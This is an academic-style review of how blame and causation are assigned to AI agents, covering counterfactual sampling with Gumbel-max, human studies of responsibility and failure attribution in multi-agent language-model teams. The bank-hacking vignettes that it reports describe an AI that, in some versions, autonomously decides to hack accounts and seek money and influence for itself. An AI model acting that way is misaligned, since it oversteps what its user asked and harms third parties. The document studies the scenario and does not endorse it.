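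Another remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. But an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a habitual one. Suppose an excellent judge of character interviews someone for a job as a security guard. The interviewer would notice a settled disposition to steal, but might not foresee one random theft. Random trials would therefore make stealing look like a better strategy than it is.

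An intervention on the agent's output avoids both the misleading proof and the division by zero, because it replaces the rule that determines the act. But one first has to separate the agent from its surroundings. This looks easy to an outsider, who draws the boundary when stating the problem. It is harder for an agent if other parts of the world run the same program or predict what it will do. In the two wards that share a nurse, a robot considering a call has to decide whether to assume the other robot calls too. If it imagines changing only its own output, it will assume the other stays silent. But if both robots run the same deterministic code on the same readings, one cannot call without the other calling too.

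An investigator can choose where to intervene and compare the results of several choices. Investigators still have reason to be careful with a robot's own testimony because of the puzzle. A robot might report that a call would have harmed the patient when it had inferred this from the fact that it was not going to call. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how agents work out the consequences of acts they will not perform. They are not predicting that real machines will make this mistake.

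### Holding chance fixed

Some programs can respond differently to the same input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler then picks one at random using those probabilities. If a language model decides whether the care robot calls, rerunning the night could produce a call even if we change nothing. So if the robot calls in a rerun with a better prompt, that doesn't show that the better prompt would have changed the decision on the night. We need to know what the robot would have done with the better prompt and the same random draws.

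*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a language model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new random draws, the next sentence may thank the user for asking instead. With the original draws, the answer continues that purple is the colour of lavender. Reusing the random seed would not be enough, because the edited input has a different number of tokens and the draws no longer line up. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every step and reuse it in the counterfactual run.

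Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max rule. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. If the random numbers are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each option with exactly its original probability.

Suppose that with the original prompt the care robot stays silent with probability 0.6 and calls with probability 0.4. On the night of the fall, the random numbers were 0.5 for silence and 0.3 for a call. The table uses the same two random numbers for all three prompts.

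| Prompt | Probability of silence | Probability of a call | Total for silence | Total for a call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 0.3 = −0.62 | Silence |
| Slightly better | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | −0.69 + 0.3 = −0.39 | Silence |
| Much better | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | −0.36 + 0.3 = −0.06 | Call |

Under the rule, the program will choose the same option again unless that option's probability has fallen relative to that of some other option. Chatzi and colleagues consider this property, called counterfactual stability, desirable because it keeps the counterfactual text similar to the original.

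If nobody recorded the random numbers, we can infer them from the result, as in Pearl's abduction step. Ravfogel and colleagues do this for text by sampling random numbers that would have produced the words they observed. Suppose we know only that the robot stayed silent. The probability that it would have called with the much better prompt is then (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. This is lower than 0.7 because the silence is evidence that the random numbers favoured silence. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals of this kind always make the observed token more probable. Here, the probability of silence rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

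One can also keep the randomness fixed and change the model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes running two language models on the same random numbers. An investigator could use this method to ask whether another model would have made the same mistake given the same random numbers.

### A series of decisions

Chance also affects the patient, and an accident may follow several decisions. The Gumbel-max rule can handle these cases too. Oberst and Sontag used it in reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a series of decisions, before anyone applied it to language models. To judge one decision, we keep everything that came before it, change the decision, and replay what follows with the same random factors.

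Suppose another patient sits up in bed. He stands up with probability 0.5, or 0.2 if one robot speaks to him. If he stands, he falls with probability 0.4, or 0.1 if a second robot extends a handrail. Neither robot acts, and the patient stands up and falls.

| Act we change | Probability of preventing the fall, with new random factors | Probability of preventing the fall, with the same random factors |
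|---|---|---|
| First robot speaks | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| Second robot extends the handrail | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The first robot's omission looks slightly worse if the random factors are drawn again, but the second robot's looks worse if they are kept the same. This is because a patient who stood up despite the first robot's words would have fallen again under the same random factors, but would have a 0.6 chance of staying on his feet under new ones. An investigator who reruns the incident many times with new random factors could therefore blame the wrong robot more.

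The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that outcomes follow the Gumbel-max rule. This is reasonable for a sampler that uses the rule, but no one can check whether it holds for the patient's body.

### Counterfactuals that data cannot settle

Different samplers can produce the same probabilities and still support different counterfactuals. For example, two samplers might each draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give every option a range as wide as its probability. One orders the ranges alphabetically, so "call" always comes before "silence", while the other puts the more probable option first.

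| Order of the options | With the original prompt | With the much better prompt | Probability that a robot that stayed silent would have called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | Call below 0.4, silence above | Call below 0.7, silence above | 0.5 |
| More probable first | Silence below 0.6, call above | Call below 0.7, silence above | 1 |

If the alphabetical sampler produced silence, the random number was above 0.4, and half of the numbers from 0.4 to 1 would have produced a call with the better prompt. If the other sampler produced silence, the number was below 0.6, and every number in that range would have produced a call with the better prompt. A third sampler could draw a separate random number for each prompt, which would make the probability of a call with the better prompt 0.7.

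All three call with probability 0.4 under the original prompt and 0.7 under the better one. Neither a record of the robot's decisions nor a trial that assigned the prompts at random could distinguish them. The two wards compared at the start differed in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues note more generally that two models can predict the same results for every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel-max rule as simple and long used in research on how people choose, but accept that there are other natural options.

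The disagreement can decide a court case. Suppose the hospital wrote the original prompt, the robot stayed silent and the patient fell. The better prompt would have prevented the fall if it had led to a call and a nurse was free. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with the alphabetical sampler and 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 with the other. If the court asks whether the better prompt would more probably than not have prevented the injury, the hospital wins if the robot used the alphabetical sampler and loses if it used the other. Yet the hospital took the same care with either sampler, and its patients faced the same risk.

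If the robot had recorded its random number, an investigator could use it and the sampler's code to work out exactly what that software would have done in the counterfactual case. But the answer would depend on the order in which the sampler listed the options, and it is hard to see why blame should depend on that. A manufacturer could even choose the order that made its robots look best in investigations.

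Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness avoids the problem because it uses only the probabilities before the act. With the original prompt, the risk of a fall is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.072. With the better prompt, it is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.051. The hospital's delta for choosing the original prompt is therefore 0.021, whichever sampler the robot uses. Claims about what would have happened that night are less secure, so unless there is a good reason to prefer one model of chance, an investigator should report a range, in this case 0.35 to 0.7.

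### The care-robot case

By McCarthy's definition, the robot could have called a nurse even if its program would have kept it silent every night, and it could have prevented the injury if a nurse was free. If no sensor reading would have made it call, we can also criticize the program, and the developer too if a better design was available.

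## How well the definitions match human judgements of blame

Researchers usually test a definition of causation or blame on cases where the right verdict seems obvious, such as two assassins who shoot at the same moment. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, write that Halpern and his colleagues aim to match people's considered judgements. By that standard, a definition fails if people still reject its verdicts after thinking them over. Lagnado and colleagues also report an objection from the philosopher Clark Glymour and others that intuitions about such cases cover only a few of the possible causal structures, and that adding variables to the simple examples creates new problems for the definitions.

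The match matters in practice because decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) note in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. A definition that departed far from common sense would therefore often conflict with the decisions of judges and juries. But the effect of prompts in the experiments on ignorant agents suggests that people's ratings can also be mistaken.

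When a definition disagrees with people's judgements of blame, either the definition or the judgements may be wrong. Comparing two cases that people rate differently can help to tell which. If the accused could reasonably mention the difference in her defence, a definition that ignores it is probably incomplete. If the cases differ only in how they are described, the ratings show a bias that a program should not copy.

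### Intention and permissibility in trolley cases

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) asked 100 people online about Hank, who throws a switch to divert a trolley onto a side track. In 11 versions of the story, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track.

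Their model uses a definition of intention similar to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. It removes an outcome from Hank's decision problem and checks whether his best plan changes. But an observer doesn't know what Hank wants, so the model also infers his desires from his act. The observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that Hank wants everybody dead. If he doesn't, the probability that he wants the people on a track dead is 0.05 for each track.

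Suppose there are five strangers on the main track and one on the side track. Without the random variation that the model adds to Hank's values, an observer who sees him throw the switch should think it 5% likely that he intended to kill the man on the side track. With one stranger on the main track and two on the side track, the probability is 100%, because only somebody who wanted deaths would throw the switch. The random variation brings the two probabilities closer together. If the person on the main track is Hank's brother, Hank might throw the switch only because he values his brother more than strangers.

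To predict permissibility, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave a weight of 0.8 to the probability that Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lost. Across all the questions combined, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, but one with three reached 0.95. Participants found the act more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed the brother. In every version of the scenario, more participants thought Hank acted to save people than thought he acted to kill.

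The model fits people's judgements impressively well, but the experiment hardly tests the part of the definition that separates a means from a side effect. All 11 versions had the same layout, in which nobody's death was needed to save anyone else. They differed in what Hank might have wanted. For the Loop case, where the trolley has to hit the man, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible than in the ordinary case. Their model explains this because it implies that Hank intends the trolley to hit the man.

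Any doctrine that only permits or forbids an act has trouble explaining that finding. Double effect forbids diverting the trolley in Loop, but a small majority of respondents in the earlier study permitted it. Triple effect permits it in both cases, so it can't explain why fewer people permit it in Loop. A graded measure can fit both results.

### How close a team member came to making the difference

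The trolley experiments concern one agent. To study several, Lagnado and colleagues used a game in which each player must click on a moving dot enough times before time runs out. Suppose a team wins only if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. The team loses. Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/(1 + k), gives A these degrees of responsibility for the loss:

| Players who failed | Results that would have to change before A's mattered | A's degree |
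|---|---|---|
| All four | C's and D's | 1/3 |
| All except C | D's | 1/2 |
| All except B | B's, C's and D's | 1/4 |

In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) report three experiments in which people did blame a player like A more when C succeeded than when B did. Equal blame for everyone who failed could not explain this, since three players failed in both cases. But when all four failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although each of the four was two changes away from making a difference.

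Lagnado and colleagues explain this by a player's criticality, which is how important the player seems before anybody has played. They recruited 40 people online, who first rated how critical player A was in several challenges and then how responsible A was for various results. A simple rule predicted the criticality ratings with a correlation of 0.97. The rule gives a player a criticality of 1 if the team cannot win without that player, and splits that 1 equally among players if any one of them would be enough.

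A rival measure, the probability that A's result would decide the game, had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's judgements. For a player who can either succeed or fail, this measure is the same as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's delta. Suppose a team has four players and each of the others succeeds with probability 0.5. If all four must succeed, A's success raises the chance of winning from 0 to 0.125. If one success is enough, it raises the chance from 0.875 to 1. Delta is 0.125 in both challenges, but people consider A far more critical in the first. The proportion of the chance of winning that A's failure removes does capture the difference, since it is the whole chance in the first challenge and an eighth of it in the second. Lagnado and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind for uncertain cases.

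Both criticality and closeness to making a difference affected responsibility ratings, which ran from 0 to 100. In one set of challenges with the same structure, A's average rating was 48 if two other results would have had to change before A's could make a difference, 58 if one would, and at least 82 if A's own result decided the game. In two other situations, A was one change away from making a difference, but the rating was 66 when the team needed A and 25 when others could have taken A's place.

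| Model | Correlation with ratings of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 |
| But-for test alone | 0.74 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree alone | 0.77 |
| But-for test and criticality | 0.89 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree and criticality | 0.90 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure improves only slightly on the but-for test in these totals, because the two give similar predictions for most of the challenges. The 48 and the 58 are better evidence for the measure, because A made no difference in either situation, so the but-for test would assign A no responsibility.

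Using criticality to explain judgements of responsibility may be partly circular. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, report that judgements of criticality are closely linked to thoughts about responsibility. If people judge how critical a player is by imagining who would be responsible for a defeat, their judgements of criticality already depend in part on their judgements of responsibility.

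People also respond to features of an act that could not have affected the result. In an earlier game, players estimated the number of triangles in a figure, and in one condition the team lost if anyone was wrong by more than 2. Participants blamed a player who was wrong by 4 more than one who was wrong by 3, although either error was enough to lose. In *Attributing Responsibility*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) consider it a major limitation of existing models that they do not account for people sometimes holding individuals responsible when their contribution made no relevant difference. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) therefore bases responsibility on both what the act reveals about the person and its causal role.

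### A driver and an AI system taking turns

The players in these games act independently, but *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, studies a task in which one decision affects the next. It builds on the counterfactual simulation model, which Gerstenberg describes in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*. In this model, people judge whether one billiard ball caused another to go into a pocket by imagining the scene without the first ball.

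In the driving task, Jane and an AI system share a car and try to reach her workplace on time. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows which roads are congested, and neither knows about accidents. One of them drives first, and partway through the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way. Her answer is the decision of interest. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys, all of which got Jane to work late, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Jane and the AI each were.

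The journeys came in eight pairs. Within each pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same decision, but congestion differed, so the opposite decision would have succeeded in one journey and failed in the other. The pairs resemble two nights in the ward, one with a nurse free and one with every nurse busy. On average, participants rated Jane 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect may be zero.

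The full model combines the chance that the other decision would in fact have succeeded, which is judged with hindsight, with how strongly one would have expected Jane to make that decision, given what she believed. The second quantity is similar to delta because it depends only on how much better the other decision looked to her. If that decision seemed 0.3 more likely to succeed, the model gives it a probability of 0.92, and if it seemed 0.3 less likely, 0.08.

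Together, the measures from counterfactual simulation predicted the average ratings of Jane, the human driver, with a correlation of 0.83. A model that used only how long Jane had driven reached 0.38, and adding the number of obstacles raised this to 0.54.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compared six models on how well they predicted ratings not used to fit them, and most of the full model's predictive accuracy came from what Jane could expect. The model with only this expectation scored 5.0 below the full model, with a standard error of 3.6, so the gap could be due to chance. The model with only the hindsight quantity scored 54.8 below the full model, the worst result of the six.

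Counterfactual simulation predicted people's ratings of the AI much less well than their ratings of Jane. A model of what would have happened without the AI's help correlated at 0.64 with ratings of the AI, while the time the AI had spent driving correlated at 0.96. None of the formal accounts measures blame by time spent driving. But ratings of the AI varied little, and the pairs of journeys were designed to test Jane's alternative decision, not anything the AI might have done differently.

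The averages also hide large differences between people. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the six models of Jane's responsibility to each participant separately, driving time was the best predictor for 21 of the 50, and the full model was best for only 3. A formula's fit to the average judgements is therefore weak evidence that most people reason that way.

### The same act by a person and by an AI system

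Carro and Lagnado varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In their stories, hundreds of bank accounts are hacked after a user talks to an AI. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated each agent's causal role and blame, and how likely the losses would have been without that agent's contribution. In the main study, about 160 people each read one of three versions.

| What the AI decided | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Likelihood of losses without Henry | Likelihood of losses without the AI |
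|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Henry told it to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 24 | 22 |
| The means: Henry told it to make money quickly | 50 | 74 | 41 | 19 |
| The goal and the means | 49 | 73 | 48 | 29 |

Ratings of causation followed the same pattern as ratings of blame. In the first row, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without Henry as without the AI, yet they blamed Henry far more, so answers to the but-for question cannot explain the gap. Henry wanted the bank hacked, and participants may have thought that the AI only did as it was told.

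The lower two rows are nearly the same, although in the third row the AI chose to seek money and influence for itself. Henry had only told it that he hoped to fund a political campaign. It is hard to name anything he should have done differently, but participants blamed him about as much as the user who gave a vague and careless order.

Another study of 160 people swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table combines the blame ratings from both studies.

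| Role | A person in this role | An AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Gives only the vague order to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Receives the vague order and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

People got more blame than AI systems in every role. This could be a bias, since the formal definitions don't depend on whether an agent is human. It could also reflect a difference in autonomy, which Carro and Lagnado suggest participants saw between people and AI. Participants may have assumed that an AI tool, unlike a person, cannot refuse a criminal order. The two would then have different options, which is a fair reason to blame them differently. This assumption would also explain why a person who gives an order to an obedient machine gets more blame than a machine that gives one to a person. It explains the last row less well,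 because nobody ordered the crime in that case.

Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for the original and swapped roles rather than assigning participants at random, and the groups' average ages were about 38 and 45. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from who took part.

Two more studies added other parties. In one, a developer had either released the AI despite knowing that it could attack banks or skipped the tests that might have revealed this. Participants gave the developer a large causal role. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user, significantly so when the AI had chosen the means, but hardly changed ratings of the AI. In the other study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who gave the vague order fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same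 thing. This group was recruited separately, which may explain the drop. If it does not, a definition should not reproduce the effect.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible when the AI had acted on its own initiative. But that idea concerns who can justly be held responsible, and the ratings show only that the public will hold somebody responsible, not that anybody deserves it.

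### Therapists and the alternatives people name

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, uses a scenario in which a clinician refers a patient to an AI or human therapist on a helpline, and the patient harms herself a few hours later. The therapist is warm, follows a script or is uncaring. The 298 participants rated the therapist, the clinician, and the person who had designed the AI or trained the human. One question was how likely the outcome would have been "if it weren't for the agent".

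Participants did not blame the AI therapist significantly more or less than the human one. When the therapist was scripted or uncaring, though, they thought the human was better able to foresee the harm. Under a definition that requires foresight, the AI should have received less blame in those cases. Participants blamed the uncaring human therapist more than the trainer, but blamed the AI and its developer about equally. They may have seen the developer as more closely connected to the AI's actions than a trainer is to a therapist's.

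Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, showing which alternatives they considered. Counterfactuals appeared in 34% of explanations when the therapist was uncaring, 31% when it followed a script and 13% when it was warm. People wrote that the founder should have trained the software better, that the AI should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language, and that the clinician should have researched the service. When the therapist was warm, they more often mentioned the patient's own choice.

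Most of these alternatives replace a lapse with what someone in that role should have done. People are unlikely to list every act that was physically possible. The explanations were not entirely spontaneous, because participants had just answered a question about what would have happened without each agent, but that question did not tell them which alternative act to imagine.

Other findings suggest that norms and control guide the choice. Carro and Lagnado report earlier research in which people usually saw the later of two agents as the main cause, but this preference almost disappeared when only the earlier agent had broken a norm. The experiments on ignorant agents fit this pattern, since participants thought first of the agent informing herself mainly when that was easy to do.

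### Which accounts the findings favour

No single definition fits all of these results.

| Finding | Favours | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| People judge Hank by what he probably wanted | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, with uncertainty about the agent's utilities | Permissibility tests that ignore the agent's desires |
| Players can be responsible for a loss that they could not have prevented alone | Chockler and Halpern's degrees, and causal accounts | The but-for test and the strict strategic reading |
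| Ratings of Jane depend mainly on what she could expect | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's delta | Judging a decision by hindsight |
| A user who orders a crime gets more blame than the AI that carries it out | Accounts that consider intention or quality of will | Blame based on the but-for test alone |
| People imagine the therapist or developer meeting a standard | Default acts set by duties | Comparison with every possible act |

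Delta matches people's judgements about Jane well but matches their judgements of criticality in teams poorly, so these experiments support it more as a measure of a single agent's choice than as a way to divide responsibility. The ratings of the AI driver do not support any one account over the others.

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written stories that tell participants explicitly what the protagonist did and thought, as *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) points out. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. After a real incident, the manufacturer, the user and the victim would argue about whether the AI had made that decision itself. A vignette can therefore show how people use a fact about an agent's intention once they accept it, but not how they would establish that fact from logs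 and behaviour.

A study that uses only one story cannot separate the effect of the AI's autonomy from the effect of the story's details. Participants might judge a bank hacking differently from a patient's fall, and they might take more care if their ratings decided whether someone paid compensation.

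## Whether language models can find who was at fault by counterfactual reasoning

After a real incident, an investigator may have only a log of what each agent did, with no causal model. A language model could help if it could read the log and work out which act, if changed, would have prevented the incident. Most tests of this ability come from engineers who want to know why a team of AI agents failed at a task, a problem they call failure attribution. Other researchers give language models written cases and ask who is to blame.

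### The decisive error

In these teams, language models with different roles, such as planning, searching the web or writing code, take turns. When a team fails, a step is a decisive error if correcting it and letting the team continue from there would have led to success. This is the but-for test applied to a single step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps may pass the test, and that the convention is to choose the earliest and hold the agent that took it responsible.

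The best-known test set, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Software assembled the teams in 126 runs. The other 58 come from a hand-built team of five specialised agents, and their logs are up to 130 steps long. The simplest way to use a language model is to show it the whole log at once. Other methods show it the log step by step or have it repeatedly choose which half contains the error.

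### Imagining a corrected run and replaying one

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model to follow Pearl's three steps. The model first infers why an agent made a suspicious move, for example because of a false assumption. It then states the smallest correction, imagines the next three to five turns and predicts whether the team would have succeeded. The model does all of this in one reply, without anyone running the team again. Pearl's prediction step calculates the result from equations, but here the model has to guess it from the log.

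Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, rerun teams only to produce training examples. They give a language model the failed run and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, the model proposes a small correction that does not reveal the solution, and the team continues from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the one at fault. They also corrupt single steps in successful runs and keep the runs that then fail. They used the resulting 2,000-plus labelled runs to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B. In the tests, AgenTracer-8B reads the log without rerunning the team.

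The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When. The first four rows come from Weng and colleagues. The last two come from Zhang and colleagues, with the correct answer to the task withheld.

| Method and language model | Agent, 126 runs | Step, 126 runs | Agent, 58 runs | Step, 58 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, gpt-oss-120b | 63.5 | 16.7 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| Step by step, gpt-oss-120b | 49.2 | 27.8 | 53.4 | 19.0 |
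| Repeated halving, gpt-oss-120b | 46.8 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 13.8 |
| Pearl's three steps, gpt-oss-120b | 65.4 | 47.5 | 58.6 | 29.3 |
| Whole log, Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 19.0 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |

Every method finds the agent at fault more often than the faulty step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. Weng and colleagues' method, which follows Pearl's three-step procedure, finds the faulty step most often, but much of this advantage may come from the fact that they also number the steps in the log, rather than from causal reasoning. Without the numbers, their method finds the step in only 17.8% of the 126 runs, hardly more than the plain prompt, although it finds the agent about as often as before. The model may often have recognised the faulty message but miscounted its position.

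When the steps are numbered, leaving out abduction lowers accuracy at identifying the step at fault by 6 percentage points on the 126 runs, and leaving out prediction lowers it by 7. Abduction and prediction therefore both seem to help, but a fair comparison would also need results for the plain prompt with numbered steps, which Weng and colleagues do not report. In another of their tables, the final version of the method reaches only 43.8% and 23.1% on the two sets. They also say that an AI system did about 95% of the work on the paper and advise readers to evaluate the findings critically.

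*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that success in attributing failures depends on both how the log is represented and which model is used.

Training on replayed runs made a large difference to AgenTracer-8B. The model it started from, Qwen3-8B, found the step in 5.6% of the 126 runs and 3.4% of the other 58. But AgenTracer-8B beat Claude Sonnet 4 by only one run on the 58, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the 126.

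The training labels may also mark too early a step as the error. A team that restarts from a corrected step may succeed by luck, even if the correction was irrelevant. Suppose this happens in 10% of reruns and the real error is at step 11. The chance that at least one of the first ten reruns succeeds by luck and ends the search too soon is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. *Who&When Pro* avoids the search by exactly replaying the first part of a successful run and then inserting an error. This produced 12,326 failures whose faulty step is known in advance, though inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those agents make on their own.

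### Several steps could have saved the run

Suppose three agents watch the ward. At step 2, the first records an unsteady patient as steady. At step 5, the second relies on this record and does not call a nurse. At step 8, the third sees the patient sway and does nothing, and the patient falls. If a nurse was free and correcting any one of these steps would have prevented the fall, all three are decisive errors. The usual convention is to select the first agent, although the third had the clearest warning.

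Other conventions would select different agents. *SearchAuditor* (2026) prompts the model to choose the step that established the wrong path, on the grounds that almost any failed run could have been rescued later. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) breaks ties in favour of the first point that blocked recovery. Both rules can be useful for debugging, but neither is a principle for assigning blame.

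A model can get a low score simply because the prompt doesn't say which convention the labels follow. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 39 failed runs on airline tasks, where the labels mark the step at which the agent gave up, on average 87% of the way through the run. GPT-4o tended to choose an early cause instead. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only 6 times. Always naming the last step was more accurate. Another model's accuracy roughly doubled when the prompt explained the convention, but it was still lower than the accuracy of always naming the last step.

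Experts also disagree about which step was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. In, Kim and colleagues argue that models scored low on earlier tests largely because those tests accepted only one answer. When they asked a model the same question several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views.

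This is a good objection to treating a single label as the truth. But if several answers count as correct and the model gets several attempts, it will also be right more often by chance.

Some methods divide responsibility among steps or agents instead of assigning it all to one. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does this with the Shapley value, as does *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) for steps that interact. The latter can also let the agent choose again at a given step and measure how the results change. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, choosing again won't change the results, even though correcting the step might save the run.

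### Scoring a diagnosis by what happens next

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A second language model reads the log of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue.

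The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore also replay the original action at the same step, and continue five times from each version. They define causal repair as

(share of successes with the replacement) − (share of successes with the original action).

As a control, the program replayed a randomly chosen step with nothing changed, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Counting those successes as repairs would have given credit to a diagnosis that contained no information.

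Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failures. The highest score was 51.3 percentage points, for Grok 4.7, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63, and the lowest was 32.3. No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can therefore often find a correction that works, at least in this setting, but the test does not show which model is best. Canale and Soulis selected failures that the agents repeated consistently, so the results may not apply to occasional mistakes.

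A failed run can sometimes be fixed at more than one step. In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five after the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, after which it succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none after the original action. Under the earliest-step convention, the answer would be step 34, although correcting step 43 worked more often.

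A model can agree with the others about which step was faulty and still be worse than many of them at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of agreement, choosing the step that the other models chose most often in 87% of the runs, but it ranked eighth for causal repair. A model can also repair a run without knowing the answer. Some of the tasks included images, and in many failures the agent had never opened them. Two models that could read only text still did well on these tasks, apparently because they could tell the agent to open an image without interpreting it themselves.

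A single diagnosis is also not very stable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them. A court that relied on one diagnosis could reach a different conclusion if it asked for another.

Diagnosis may be easier when a model is told that the run failed. In a second test, the models received each run step by step, without its outcome, and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6. The scores of three other models did not change significantly, so Canale and Soulis leave open whether the drop is specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

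### When the replay takes a different course

Replays can mislead if the program does not restore everything that affected the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each with nothing changed. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 when the tool failure rate was 0.05, and in 20 when it was 0.2.

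The saved states looked identical to the originals, but they left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the fault by comparing restored copies with the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed it, because five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed. Once they also restored the position, all 24 states matched.

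The experiment used no language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so it demonstrates a flaw in replay but doesn't show how often that flaw leads to a wrong attribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers report how often an unchanged replay matches the original before they draw conclusions from a changed one. Exact matching may be impossible for language models on a company's servers, so researchers would then have to compare the results of many replays.

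The replays in *ReplayRCA* meet part of this standard. The shop has no randomness of its own, and the program checks that every recorded action produces exactly the same response as before. Only the agent's choices vary, so each version is continued five times. Five continuations are enough to measure an average over 62 failures, but they give only a rough estimate for any single failure. An action that works half the time has about a 1 in 5 chance of succeeding in at least four of the five.

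Replaying a run with the mistake corrected gives better evidence than asking a model to imagine the corrected run, if someone can restore the surroundings to their earlier state. This is possible for software agents in a simulated shop. It isn't possible for a robot in a hospital, because staff can restore the robot's program but can't return the patient to their earlier condition.

### A faulty step is not yet a blameworthy act

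Causal repair resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's delta, but it uses the actual state of the world instead of the agent's probabilities. An investigator who could restore the ward exactly as it was on the night of the fall would find that calling a nurse lowers the risk from 1 to 0 if a nurse was free and leaves it at 1 otherwise. The robot's delta was 0.07 in both cases.

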